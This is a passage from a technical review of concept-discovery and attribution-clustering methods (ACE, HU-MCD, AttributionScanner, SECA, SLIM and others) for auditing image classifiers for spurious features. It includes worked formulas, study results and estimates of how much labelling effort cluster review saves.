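Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether the clusters made sense to 30 people. In the first test, participants saw six images and had to find the one that did not belong. They were right on 99% of the questions built from ACE's clusters and 97% of those built from hand-labelled concepts. In the second, they had to choose the more meaningful of two groups, four segments from one cluster or four random segments of the same class, and they chose the cluster 95.6% of the time.

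Naming the sets was harder. Participants described each chosen set in one word, and on average 56% used the most common word or a synonym of it. The two most common words together made up 77% of the answers. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". A reviewer deciding whether a feature is core or spurious might well judge a face and a whole person differently.

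Some clusters were incoherent, though none of these ranked among the five most important for any class. Others looked like duplicates. For example, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts with similarly high scores, and Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents them differently.

### Segments without grey borders

ACE's clusters may also reflect how it prepares the segments. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben et al., 2023) argues that superpixels follow colours in the photograph and may not match anything the network distinguishes. Stretching a segment distorts its shape and erases its scale, and the grey filling produces images unlike any in the training data. *FACE* (2025) reports that, for ResNet-34 on 10,000 ImageNet images, removing or inserting ACE's concepts affected the predictions much less than removing or inserting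 concepts from matrix factorisation. It names artificial edges and fragmented superpixels as a likely cause.

*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) changed both how images are cut into regions and how those regions are processed. Its method, HU-MCD, gets regions from the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects and their parts in arbitrary photographs. The method uses 400 training photographs per class and keeps the finest available division, ignoring regions that cover less than 1% of the image. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, that limit is about the area of a 22-by-22-pixel square, so a small timestamp could fall below it.

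To avoid filling and stretching, the procedure sends the photograph and the region's mask through the network together. After each layer, it discards values that depend only on pixels outside the mask, as if the network were running on an irregularly shaped image. This is difficult at the region's edges, where a filter covers pixels on both sides. An earlier version of the technique filled the outside with averages of neighbouring pixels, but this could turn a small, tightly outlined tyre into a uniform patch with no shape.

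Grobrügge and colleagues therefore apply the mask only after the first layer has processed the whole photograph. This lets in a narrow band of surroundings, which preserves the region's outline. If a mask covers more than a quarter of the image, they shrink it, because a mask of the background would otherwise reveal the shape of the object in front of it.

HU-MCD then clusters the regions with sparse subspace clustering, which Vielhaben and colleagues had used before. The algorithm expresses each region's list of activations as a combination of as few other lists as possible, links each list to those in its combination, and applies spectral clustering to the links. Subspace clustering can group a faint and a strong instance of the same pattern because the activations of one are roughly a multiple of the other's, whereas k-means separates them if their activations lie far apart. The number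 of clusters equals the average number of regions per photograph.

### How much of a prediction the concepts explain

ACE does not measure what its filters throw away. HU-MCD does, by a calculation that it takes from Vielhaben and colleagues. Each concept is a *subspace*, a set of directions in the last layer's features that covers the main variation within one cluster. One further subspace, the remainder, contains every direction at right angles to all the concepts. Any list of features $\phi$ then splits into one part $\phi^l$ per concept and a part $\phi^\perp$ in the remainder. Since the class score is a weighted sum of features, with weights $w$ and a constant $b$, it splits in the same way:

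$$\phi \cdot w + b = \sum_l \phi^l \cdot w + \phi^\perp \cdot w + b$$

Each term is the contribution of one concept to this prediction, and together they give the exact score. For the class as a whole, completeness is the share of the squared length of the weights that lies within the concepts:

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{|w^\perp|^2}{|w|^2}$$

Suppose the last layer has two features, with $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = 0$, and the only concept lies along the first feature. An image with $\phi = (2, 1)$ has a score of $2 \times 3 + 1 \times 4 = 10$, of which the concept contributes 6, or 60%. Completeness is $1 - 16/25 = 0.36$. It is the same for every image because, unlike the contribution, it depends only on the weights and the concepts. Completeness also grows with the number of concept directions, whatever they mean. A random subspace with half of all dimensions would reach about 0.5 on average, so a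 high value is impressive only if the concepts span few dimensions.

The split is exact only if all operations after the chosen layer are linear. Grobrügge and colleagues used the last layer of ResNet-50, which meets this condition. For earlier layers, Vielhaben and colleagues suggest replacing the rest of the network with a linear approximation.

### HU-MCD against earlier methods

Grobrügge and colleagues compared HU-MCD with ACE and with MCD, the method of Vielhaben and colleagues, on ten ImageNet classes. MCD clusters the features at each position of the last feature maps instead of cutting out regions, so its concepts appear as coarse blocks. In an online study, 41 people saw a photograph with one region highlighted and chose which of five concepts from the same class it matched. Each concept was represented by ten typical examples, and people could choose up to three concepts or none.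 They also marked which concepts they recognised and described those in one or two words. The similarity figures in the last two columns are calculated from word vectors, and 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

| Method | Regions matched correctly | Concepts recognised | Recognised, with a description not repeated for another concept | Similarity of descriptions, same concept | Similarity of descriptions, different concepts |
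|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% | 61.0% | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% | 37.8% | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% | 38.4% | 0.41 | 0.38 |

ACE's 43% and the 99% in its own study come from different tasks. Finding an odd image among six requires only that the members of a cluster look alike. Matching a new region to one of five concepts also requires that the concepts differ from one another, so it would be very hard if three of them were kinds of sea surface. The matching task is closer to what a reviewer needs. Even with HU-MCD, participants did not recognise about a third of the concepts.

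In a second comparison, Grobrügge and colleagues tested how concepts affected predictions by masking or revealing them in 500 validation photographs, following the order of importance each method assigned. When they masked concepts, accuracy fell faster with HU-MCD's order than with ACE's or MCD's. When they revealed concepts in a fully masked image, HU-MCD matched or beat MCD, and ACE did little better than a random order. They included only concepts present in at least 75% of the images, so the result does not extend to rare ones.

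One of the clusters for "tailed frog" shows human hands, presumably because people often hold the frog for the camera. Grobrügge and colleagues present it as a possible spurious correlation. The cluster establishes only that hands recur in these photographs. The contributions $\phi^l \cdot w$ provide a first estimate of how much the frog score depends on them.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar masking technique and extends the treatment of regions to vision transformers by averaging the features of the patches that overlap a region. But its concepts start from words. A procedure based on vision-language models proposes attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears", and a segmentation model searches the photographs for them. The method then keeps concepts that occur often and that together cover the labelled object. Elisha and colleagues see this selection as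 protection against incidental background in explanations, but it is a drawback for an audit because it tends to leave out hands, watermarks and water even when the classifier relies on them.

### Clustering before or after weighing

ACE and HU-MCD cluster all regions first, then test which clusters affect the class score. A reviewer can skip clusters with low scores, such as asphalt. A harder problem arises when the clustering separates regions by the wrong differences. If sky and road vary greatly between photographs, they may take up several of the 25 clusters, while a faint watermark is grouped with other pale textures. That cluster's score then applies to the whole mixture.

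The alternative is to bring in relevance before clustering. In a simple version, *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) uses layer-wise relevance propagation to compute each feature map's relevance to a prediction, then sums it over all positions. Each prediction gets a list with one number per feature map, and a clustering algorithm groups these lists across the training data into prediction strategies. Two photographs with a horse in different corners get similar lists because the sum ignores position. However, each list describes a whole prediction, so a horse and a source tag in the same photograph end up in one list. Xuan and colleagues also bring in relevance before clustering, using attribution-weighted features.

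*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) separates the concepts within a prediction as well. The method takes the activations $a$ at one location and a second list $c$, which records how strongly the class score responds to each activation. With layer-wise relevance propagation, $c$ is simply each activation's relevance divided by the activation. If the columns of a matrix $U_k$ span subspace $k$, the relevance of that subspace is

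$$R_k = (U_k^\top a)^\top (U_k^\top c)$$

so a subspace matters only if the activations are strong in it and the class score responds to them.

Suppose a layer has one activation for plain background and one for watermarks. At one location, $a = (10, 0)$ and $c = (0, 0)$, since the score doesn't depend on the background. At another, $a = (0, 2)$ and $c = (0, 3)$. A method that maximizes the average squared activation selects the background direction, which scores 50 against 2 for the watermark. A method that maximizes average relevance, the product of $a$ and $c$ along a direction, selects the watermark direction, which scores 3 against 0 for the background.

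To obtain several concepts, Chormai and colleagues divide the layer into $K$ subspaces at right angles to one another and adjust them to maximise

$$M_k^{0.5}\, M_n^{2}\, \big[\max(0, R_{k,n})\big], \qquad M^p[t] = \big(\text{mean of } t^p\big)^{1/p}$$

where $n$ runs over 10,000 sampled locations, 20 from each of 500 photographs. The inner mean, over locations, is larger for relevances of 4 and 0 (2.8) than for 2 and 2 (2), so it favours subspaces that respond strongly in a few places. The outer mean, over subspaces, has the opposite preference. It gives 1 for 4 and 0 but 2 for 2 and 2, which prevents one subspace from taking all the relevance.

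Chormai and colleagues also reran the optimisation with $a$ in place of $c$, which removes only the model's response. This comparison gives the most direct evidence on whether relevance should come first. They covered patches of each image in the order set by the concepts' maps and measured the area under the curve of the class score, where lower is better. Using relevance lowered the area in five of six combinations of network, dataset and attribution method, for example from 3.20 to 2.81 for VGG16 on ImageNet, and made no difference in the sixth. Three of the five gains were smaller than the largest error bar for their setting, so the advantage looks real but modest.

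### The carton watermark as a test

Chormai and colleagues used the watermark on ImageNet's carton photographs to compare their subspaces with clusters of whole attribution maps. They extracted four subspaces from a middle layer of VGG16, and the maps for the fourth prominently highlighted the watermark's Chinese characters. They then took 100 other training photographs of cartons, identified by hand the 42 that had the watermark, and tested how well the fourth subspace's relevance separated these from the other 58.

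Chormai and colleagues used a modified form of Spectral Relevance Analysis as the baseline. They computed ordinary attribution maps for the photographs used to find the subspaces, condensed them by summing neighbouring scores, set negative values to zero and scaled every map to the same length. They then used k-means to form four clusters, to match the number of subspaces. They chose k-means over the original spectral clustering because it was robust and made it easy to score new photographs by their distance from a cluster's centre.

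The subspace reached an AUC of 0.909, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen photograph with the watermark above one without it about 91% of the time. The best of the four clusters reached 0.842. With only 100 photographs, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04 by a common approximation, so the gap is at best weak evidence that the subspace separates the photographs better.

The setup may also understate what a reviewer would learn from the baseline. In two of its four clusters, the three photographs nearest the centre all had the watermark, so a reviewer inspecting them could have noticed it. The AUC does not reflect this because it uses the distance to only one centre at a time, and the watermark was split between two clusters. However, the watermark was usually at the centre of the photograph, which favoured the baseline because it compares maps cell by cell. Chormai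 and colleagues expect subspaces to have a larger advantage when a spurious feature changes position, but the carton photographs could not be used to test this.

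## What does the reviewer do with the clusters?

The reviewer inspects a cluster, names what its images have in common, judges it core or spurious, and checks individual members before trusting the judgement. AttributionScanner, built by Xuan and colleagues, supports these steps on one screen. Machine-learning experts used it to audit a hair-colour classifier and a bird classifier.

### From weighted features to a mosaic

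To compute the attribution-weighted list for an image, the system resizes the Grad-CAM map to the grid of the feature maps. This gives a weight $W_{ij}$ for the features $F_{ij}$ at each location, and the list is the weighted sum:

$$F_W = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\, F_{ij}$$

Suppose a network has one feature for hair and one for mouths, and two portraits both have the features (4, 0) at the hair and (0, 4) at the mouth. The unweighted average is (2, 2) for both, so no clustering algorithm could tell them apart. If the first prediction depended mostly on the hair, with weights of 0.9 for the hair and 0.1 for the mouth, its weighted average is (3.6, 0.4). If the second depended mostly on the mouth, reversing the weights gives (0.4, 3.6).

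An algorithm called UMAP then arranges all the lists on a flat map, with similar ones close together, and k-means divides them into clusters. The members of each cluster must have an average cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its centre. If these two portraits formed a cluster by themselves, each would have a similarity of only 0.78, so the system would raise the number of clusters.

The system draws a summary picture of each cluster so that the reviewer doesn't have to open every image. It uses feature inversion, which starts from the average of the original images and adjusts the pixels until the network's features for the picture are close to the cluster's average weighted list. A penalty on abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels keeps the picture from turning into noise. Each picture fills its cluster's area on the map, and together the pictures form the *Attribution Mosaic*.

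A table next to the mosaic lists each cluster's accuracy and average confidence, and another panel shows the cluster's images with or without their attribution maps. High accuracy but high attribution scores in the wrong places suggests that the classifier is using a shortcut. If the scores are high in the right places but accuracy is low, some of the images may be mislabeled.

### How one verdict spreads to other clusters

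Once the reviewer has marked a cluster as core or spurious, the system gives the other clusters a score between 0 and 1, which Xuan and colleagues call the spuriousness probability. It links the points on the map with weights that shrink with distance, where $x_i$ is the position of point $i$ and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights fall:

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i - x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

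Dividing each point's weights by their total gives a matrix $T$, which averages over neighbours. The system then repeats the update

$$Y^{(t+1)} = \alpha\, T\, Y^{(t)} + (1-\alpha)\, Y$$

until the scores settle. Here $Y$ holds the reviewer's verdicts, $Y^{(t)}$ holds the current scores, and $\alpha$ sets how much the neighbours count against the original verdicts.

For example, the reviewer might mark one point on the map spurious and another core, with a third point linked to them by weights of 0.8 and 0.2 respectively. If the algorithm keeps separate tallies for "spurious" and "core", the third point's tallies settle at a ratio of 0.8 to 0.2 for any value of $\alpha$, so its spuriousness score is 0.8.

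Despite its name, the score measures how close a cluster is to clusters the reviewer has already judged, so it adds no independent evidence that a feature is spurious. The reviewer can override any score, and each new verdict updates the other scores.

The method assumes that core clusters lie far from spurious ones. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for a classifier with many classes. On ImageNet, for example, a cluster of huskies and a cluster of king penguins could be far apart even though both rest on core features. The researchers propose accounting for class similarity in a later version.

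### The hair-colour audit

For the first audit, Xuan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CelebA's 202,599 portraits to tell grey hair from other colours. It was 98.03% accurate. That figure is less impressive if few of the portraits show grey hair, because a classifier that labelled every portrait "not grey" would also score highly.

The system produced 50 clusters. Two of them, clusters 22 and 5, lay apart from the rest of the mosaic, and their summary pictures showed gray hair. The experts opened the attribution maps, confirmed that the high scores were on the hair, and marked both as core with the note "gray hair". The system then assigned higher spuriousness scores to many clusters on the opposite side of the mosaic.

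Some of those clusters had 100% accuracy, but their attribution maps highlighted the mouth or the eyes. Neither shows hair colour, though both may reveal age, which would explain why they helped predict it. A reviewer who opened only the clusters with many errors would have missed them.

The experts next sorted the table by spuriousness and opened cluster 35. Its false negatives were portraits labelled "gray hair" that the classifier called "not gray". Some of these portraits showed people whose hair was not grey, so the labels were wrong. The neighbouring cluster 2 contained the same kind of error. The experts separated these label errors from real misclassifications by looking at the photographs, because no general rule about accuracy could have distinguished them.

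The experts then sorted the clusters by accuracy. The classifier was right on only 72.41% of cluster 44, whose summary picture showed colourful but unrecognisable patterns. The attribution maps of its members were clearer, with high scores on the background behind each person. By the end of the audit, the experts had marked five clusters as spurious, including those for mouths, eyes and backgrounds.

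The verdicts on mouths and eyes are less straightforward than they look. The two grey-hair clusters lay apart from all the others, which suggests that most of the others contain people without grey hair. For these portraits, the map highlights whatever the classifier counted as evidence against grey hair. Dark or blond hair would be sound evidence, but a youthful mouth would not. The reviewer has to work out what counts as sound evidence for each class, which is much harder for a class defined by an absence, such as people without grey hair, than for "waterbird".

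### The bird audit

The second audit used Waterbirds, a dataset designed to make the background a spurious feature. The classifier was 85.74% accurate, and the system produced 46 clusters. The experts knew that the classifier probably relied on backgrounds, but Xuan and colleagues had them proceed as if they did not. The audit therefore shows how a known fault appears in the system, but it is weaker evidence of whether someone who did not suspect the fault would have recognised it.

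This time the experts began with cluster 38, which had the lowest accuracy. The mosaic and the attribution maps pointed to water. They marked the cluster spurious, checked the clusters that this mark had spread to, and found the same fault in cluster 41. Cluster 32 was some distance away but also had low accuracy and a high spuriousness score. Its maps highlighted land, and the classifier had labelled many of its waterbirds "landbird".

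To find out whether the fault affected the whole dataset, the experts examined clusters far from the marked ones. In clusters 34 and 5, the high scores were on the birds. The birds in cluster 34 looked very much alike, while cluster 32 combined very different birds with very similar land backgrounds. Xuan and colleagues conclude that a consistent appearance makes core features strong enough to withstand the bias.

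But a simpler explanation for the contrast between the two clusters is that the system groups images by the features that received high attribution scores. A cluster formed around backgrounds will therefore have similar backgrounds, and one formed around birds will have similar birds, even if the birds' appearance has no effect on the classifier's robustness.

The experts marked six clusters in total. In this audit, sorting by accuracy revealed the shortcut because Waterbirds contains enough birds on the "wrong" background for the shortcut to cause errors. On CelebA, it revealed the backgrounds in cluster 44 but not the mouths and eyes. Sorting by accuracy reveals a shortcut only when it causes errors, so a reviewer also has to inspect clusters with high accuracy to find the others.

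### Retraining with the verdicts

Xuan and colleagues then used the verdicts to retrain both classifiers by a method called core risk minimisation. For every image $x$ in a cluster judged spurious, it adds random noise $z$ wherever the attribution map $m$ is high:

$$x' = x + m \odot z$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication of the map and the noise. A network trained on the altered images has to rely on evidence outside the noisy regions. The attribution map serves as the mask, so the reviewer doesn't draw one, but any hair inside the high-scoring area receives noise along with the background.

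To measure the effect, they tested each classifier with noise on the spurious regions, which gives the core accuracy $a_C$, and with noise on the core regions, which gives the spurious accuracy $a_S$. *Relative core sensitivity* (RCS) divides the gap between the two by the largest gap that their average would allow:

$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{a_C - a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}, \qquad \bar a = \frac{a_C + a_S}{2}$$

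A higher value means the classifier depends more on core regions. The table reproduces Xuan and colleagues' results. For "marked clusters", only images in clusters the experts had marked received noise. For "spread verdicts", the spuriousness scores determined which clusters received noise.

| Classifier | Accuracy, no noise | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, original | 98.03% | 97.21% | 97.62% | 0.068 |
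| CelebA, marked clusters | 98.03% | 98.02% | 96.93% | 0.216 |
| CelebA, spread verdicts | 98.08% | 98.16% | 96.02% | 0.369 |
| Waterbirds, original | 85.74% | 82.99% | 82.83% | 0.005 |
| Waterbirds, marked clusters | 89.57% | 86.41% | 79.82% | 0.195 |
| Waterbirds, spread verdicts | 90.41% | 87.41% | 77.90% | 0.274 |

In the first row, core accuracy is lower than spurious accuracy, so the formula gives about −0.079 instead of the listed 0.068. Dropping the minus sign would not fix the mismatch. The other five rows agree with the formula. The most likely cause is a misprint in the core accuracy, printed in full as 97.21170. A value of 97.92117, which has nearly the same digits, would give 0.068. If so, the original classifier depended slightly more on core regions than on spurious ones, and retraining still increased the difference considerably.

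On CelebA, the RCS makes a small change look large. With the spread verdicts, the two accuracies average 97.09%, so they could differ by at most 5.82 points. They differ by 2.14, which gives an RCS of about 0.37. Even with noise on the core regions, the classifier labels 96% of the portraits correctly. Accuracy without noise rose by only 0.06 points, or about 11 portraits in a test set of 20,000.

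The gain on Waterbirds is more convincing, because accuracy on unaltered photographs rose by 4.7 points. The RCS is weaker evidence, because the retrained classifiers were trained on images with noise in spurious regions and core accuracy is measured on the same kind of image. Xuan and colleagues do not report worst-group accuracy for either dataset. They also do not compare the result with adding noise to randomly chosen clusters, which would show how much of the improvement came from the experts' verdicts.

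### What the experts thought of the system

Ten machine-learning experts took part, none of whom had seen AttributionScanner before. Six had more than five years of experience. They thought aloud as they worked, then rated the system on a seven-point scale. Eight strongly agreed that it helped them validate models, and all ten said they would use it again. Six said the system saved them effort by spreading their verdicts.

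The experts were less sure of the summary pictures. Nine found them helpful for understanding the patterns in a cluster, but two gave neutral or mildly negative answers when asked whether the pictures alone were enough to understand its contents. A reviewer also has to check the cluster's members, because the patterns in a summary picture can be unrecognisable, as in cluster 44. One expert asked for plain text such as "label: waterbirds; prediction: landbirds" instead of abbreviations like "TN".

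All of this feedback is about how the system felt to use, with no comparison to another tool. The experts' satisfaction does not show that their verdicts were right. Establishing that requires controlled studies of reviewers.

### Naming the evidence before analysing it

In AttributionScanner, the reviewer names a cluster by attaching a note to it, such as "Spurious: backgrounds". The system spreads the verdict but doesn't use the note's wording. *What do You Mean?* (Balayn, Soilis and colleagues, 2021) presents SECA, a method in which people first name the important regions of individual images. SECA then looks for patterns in the names.

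SECA computes attribution maps for a random sample of images and sends them to crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. The workers draw a box around each high-scoring area and describe what it contains, for example "cross" with the attribute "blue". Software corrects the spelling and uses k-means to merge words of similar meaning, such as "belly" and "stomach". This clustering operates on words and ignores their context, so it makes mistakes, such as grouping a lobster's antenna with terms for network equipment.

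The result is a table with one row per image and one column per concept. Each cell shows whether the concept appeared in an important region of that image. A reviewer can query combinations of concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For each query, SECA tests whether the concept and the predicted label are statistically independent. If they are not, it computes Cramér's V, which measures the strength of the association from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

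Suppose the classifier labels 150 images "ambulance" and 150 "van", and workers recorded an orange stripe in 90 of the ambulances and 15 of the vans. For a two-by-two table like this,

$$V = \frac{|90 \times 135 - 15 \times 60|}{\sqrt{105 \times 195 \times 150 \times 150}} \approx 0.52$$

where 135 and 60 are the vans and ambulances without a recorded stripe, and 105 and 195 are the totals with and without one.

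Balayn and colleagues found such combinations in a real classifier of vans and ambulances. Stripes were generally associated with "ambulance", but stripes without a flashing light were associated with "van" (V = 0.44). A cluster of striped regions could not have revealed this, because it would not show what was missing from the rest of the vehicle.

Names also let a reviewer change the level of detail. Balayn and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on lobsters, great white sharks and tench, a freshwater fish. Annotators first recorded the parts of the shark separately, and each part had a V of about 0.65 or less, compared with 0.74 for background concepts. Joining the parts with OR raised the value to 0.83. A reviewer who saw only the separate parts might have concluded that the classifier relied more on the water than on the shark.

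Balayn and colleagues tested whether SECA finds real faults by building known ones into photographs of pedestrians. In one dataset, the pictures of one sex showed the date, and those of the other showed the date and time. SECA ranked the concepts "hour" and "minute" highest, with a V of 0.93. In another, every man faced the camera and every woman faced away, and SECA returned "neck", "cheek" and "jaw" for men and "hair" for women. ACE, Ghorbani and colleagues' method for clustering image segments, mostly returned colours, such as a grey that could have come from a shirt or the pavement.

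The comparison favours SECA somewhat, because Balayn and colleagues annotated these images themselves, knowing which faults they had planted, and also decided which of ACE's clusters had a recognisable meaning. Their trial with crowd workers, on the fish classifier, is a better indication of ordinary use. The workers' annotations yielded the main expected concepts, including water for sharks, grass and trees for tench, and plates for lobsters.

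The detailed lists agreed less well. Only 48% of the concepts found with the workers' annotations matched those from the researchers' own, and they covered 61% of the researchers' list. Balayn and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to vocabulary, since the workers wrote "oyster" and "shrimp" where the researchers wrote "shellfish". Sometimes the workers were more precise, as when they distinguished a shark's caudal fin from its dorsal fin. Such precise annotation takes time, and workers averaged 28 minutes for ten images.

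A plain verdict is enough for core risk minimisation, which uses it only to choose which clusters receive noise. With a name, the developer can also see what to change in the data. In the bird audit, clusters 38 ("water") and 32 ("land") received the same verdict, but the first calls for more photographs of landbirds near water and the second for more photographs of waterbirds on land. Another reviewer can also dispute a name by looking for images that contradict it, which is hardly possible with the word "spurious" alone. Even a precise name remains a hypothesis about the cause, because Cramér's V only measures an association between the named region and the prediction.

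### Reviewers' notes and machine-written summaries

Naming a concept is especially useful when it appears in several classes. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) presents a system for people without machine learning expertise. The system runs ACE on ImageNet and clusters the resulting concepts across classes, and users browse the clusters and label them with their own notes. One concept, white fur, occurs in both "white wolf" and "Samoyed", a white breed of dog. A snowy background shared by both classes could also explain why a network mistakes Samoyeds for wolves, and a reviewer who examined one class at a time would easily miss it.

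In more recent systems, software proposes the names. *VibE* (Yuan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) summarises image subgroups and suggests possible faults, which the reviewer checks by searching for images that show a given concept and comparing subgroups. *VISLIX* also uses large pretrained models to help experts analyse groups of images and test hypotheses about them interactively, and it extends the approach to object detection.

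Xuan and colleagues chose not to use vision-language models to summarise the clusters. They warn that these models, which learn from general-purpose images and text, can produce wrong descriptions in specialised fields. On X-rays or tissue samples, a plausible but mistaken summary could lead the reviewer to judge a feature that the classifier never used. The reviewer would therefore have to check the summary against the cluster's images and attribution maps.

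## How much labelling does cluster review save?

To correct a shortcut, a developer has to add information that the training labels lack. People can supply it for one image at a time or for many at once. The most detailed form is a *pixel-level label*, a mask drawn on one image to mark which pixels should or should not matter. A group label is quicker because it involves no drawing. A verdict on a cluster can cover thousands of images, and a written description of a class covers every image in it.

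Researchers have also tried to reduce the effort of making masks. *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations* (2024) lists eye tracking, scribbles and bounding boxes among these attempts, then asks annotators only for yes-or-no answers about the model's attribution. Annotators no longer have to draw anything, but *SLIM* (Xuan, Deng and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier methods of this kind still needed an answer for every training image.

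### What masks buy

The classic way to use masks is the "right for the right reasons" loss, which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced in 2017. A loss is the quantity that training reduces. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, give it as

$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{n}\sum_{i}\Big(A_{ni}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{ni}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \gamma\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

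$y_{nk}$ is 1 if image $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives that class, and $x_{ni}$ is pixel $i$ of the image. The mask value $A_{ni}$ is 1 where the pixel should not matter and 0 elsewhere. The first term is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers. The second grows when a small change to a masked pixel would change the network's probabilities. The third penalizes large weights $\theta$, and the constants $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set how much the last two terms count.

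Suppose a classifier computes its probability $p$ of "waterbird" from two inputs, one for the bill and one for ripples, and the mask covers the ripples. If the score is a weighted sum and the ripples have weight $w$, the gradient in the second term is $w(1-2p)$. With $w = 2$ and $p = 0.9$, the gradient is −1.6, which adds $2.56\lambda$ to the loss. If the classifier reaches the same probability with a ripple weight of 0.5 and a larger bill weight, the gradient is −0.4 and the term drops to $0.16\lambda$. The bill's weight adds nothing to this term because the mask is 0 there. The first term is about 0.105 in both cases, so training favours the classifier with the smaller ripple weight.

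The second term is also zero at $p = 0.5$, so a classifier could satisfy it by outputting 0.5 for every image. $\lambda$ must therefore be set so that the second term does not outweigh the first.

### The hours for one dataset

The hair-colour audit with AttributionScanner divided CelebA's 202,599 portraits into 50 clusters. Drawing a mask for every portrait would take about 1,690 hours, or 42 40-hour weeks, assuming 30 seconds per mask. Reviewing the clusters would take 100 minutes, assuming two minutes per cluster.

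Xuan and colleagues measured how long group labels and yes-or-no answers take. They recruited 60 crowd workers for each of the two tasks and used 120 random Waterbirds images. Naming the spurious feature took 4.9 seconds an image on average, and judging whether the attribution map highlighted the right thing took 4.5. They did not time masks. The table applies their times to CelebA, where actual times could differ.

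| Human input | Number needed | Time each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 202,599 images | 30 seconds (assumed) | 1,690 hours |
| Group label | 202,599 images | 4.9 seconds (measured on Waterbirds) | 276 hours |
| Yes-or-no answer on each attribution map | 202,599 images | 4.5 seconds (measured on Waterbirds) | 253 hours |
| Verdict | 50 clusters | 2 minutes (assumed) | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Description | 2 classes | 10 minutes (assumed) | 20 minutes |

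In two minutes, a reviewer can look at 20 attribution maps for 4.5 seconds each and spend half a minute choosing a name. Different assumptions are unlikely to change which method is faster. Drawing the masks would still take 281 hours at 5 seconds each, while a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each cluster would finish in just over eight hours.

The comparison exaggerates the saving in one respect, because a developer does not have to mask every image. Koebler and colleagues corrected a skin-lesion classifier with masks for only 1,024 photographs. Software made those masks, but a person taking 30 seconds per mask could have drawn them in about eight and a half hours.

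### Why a verdict is worth less than the masks it replaces

A person can draw a mask by looking at the photograph, without knowing anything about the classifier. A cluster verdict contains no positions, so the software has to make masks from the attribution maps, and those masks contain every error in the maps. If a map covers half a watermark, training will discourage reliance on that half only. If it misses the watermark altogether, the image may end up in the wrong cluster, and no verdict on that cluster can fix the missing mask. Drawn masks also remain valid when the developer trains a new classifier, while the clusters describe only the old one.

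A verdict also covers images that the reviewer never saw. Suppose a share $q$ of a cluster's members are exceptions, such as portraits whose maps highlight the hair in a cluster judged to be about backgrounds. The chance of drawing 20 random members without meeting an exception is $(1-q)^{20}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

so a clean sample of 20 still allows, at 95% confidence, that about 14% of the members are exceptions. In an average CelebA cluster of 4,050 portraits, that would be roughly 560. To bring the limit down to 1%, the reviewer would have to check 299 members without finding an exception. At 4.5 seconds each, this takes 22 minutes per cluster and about 19 hours for all 50, still a small fraction of the time for masks.

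The calculation holds only for random samples. Kuhn and colleagues inspect the 20 images nearest each cluster's centre. These are the most typical members, so they are the least likely to include exceptions.

A large crowd study gives some idea of how well verdicts carry over to unseen images. In *Salient ImageNet* (2021), Singla and Feizi collected verdicts on individual features inside a network. Each feature serves much the same purpose as a cluster, since it picks out the images that activate it strongly. They chose 232 ImageNet classes, mainly those on which several models had the highest and lowest accuracy, and the five most important features for each. Crowd workers saw a visualisation of each feature next to a description of the class. A feature counted as core if most workers located it on the main object, and as spurious if most located it on the background or a separate object.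 The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 class-feature pairs spurious.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended this review to all 1,000 classes, with five features per class. Of the 5,000 class-feature pairs, 630 were spurious, spread across 357 classes. In 15 classes, all five features were spurious. Once a feature has been labelled, its activation map on each image can serve as a mask, so reviewers answer 5,000 questions instead of drawing masks on a huge number of photographs.

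The researchers then checked whether each map still highlighted the same visual property on many more images than the five used to visualise the feature. The maps did so for 96.5% of the core features but only 86.8% of the spurious ones. Even a correct verdict on the other 83 spurious features would not have produced dependable masks, and spurious features are the ones that most need to be located when correcting a classifier.

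### One answer per cluster

SLIM reduces the reviewer's work to one yes-or-no answer per cluster. It forms the clusters much as AttributionScanner does. The reviewer then sees only the image nearest each cluster's centre and judges whether its attribution map highlights the right thing. Label spreading, which AttributionScanner also uses, estimates the probability that each remaining image's map is right.

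SLIM discards images whose maps are probably wrong and uses the others to build a small, balanced training set. It describes each image twice, once with features weighted by the attribution map and once with features weighted by the inverse of the map. The first description should capture the object and the second its surroundings. SLIM clusters each set of descriptions separately, then samples images so that every kind of object appears in varied surroundings. Clusters with more varied members contribute more images:

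$$n_i = N\,\frac{\bar d_i}{\sum_j \bar d_j}$$

where $N$ is the total number of images to sample and $\bar d_i$ is the average distance of cluster $i$'s members from its centre. With a total of 480 images and two clusters whose average distances are 3 and 1, SLIM takes 360 from the first and 120 from the second. It applies the same rule to the surroundings within each object cluster.

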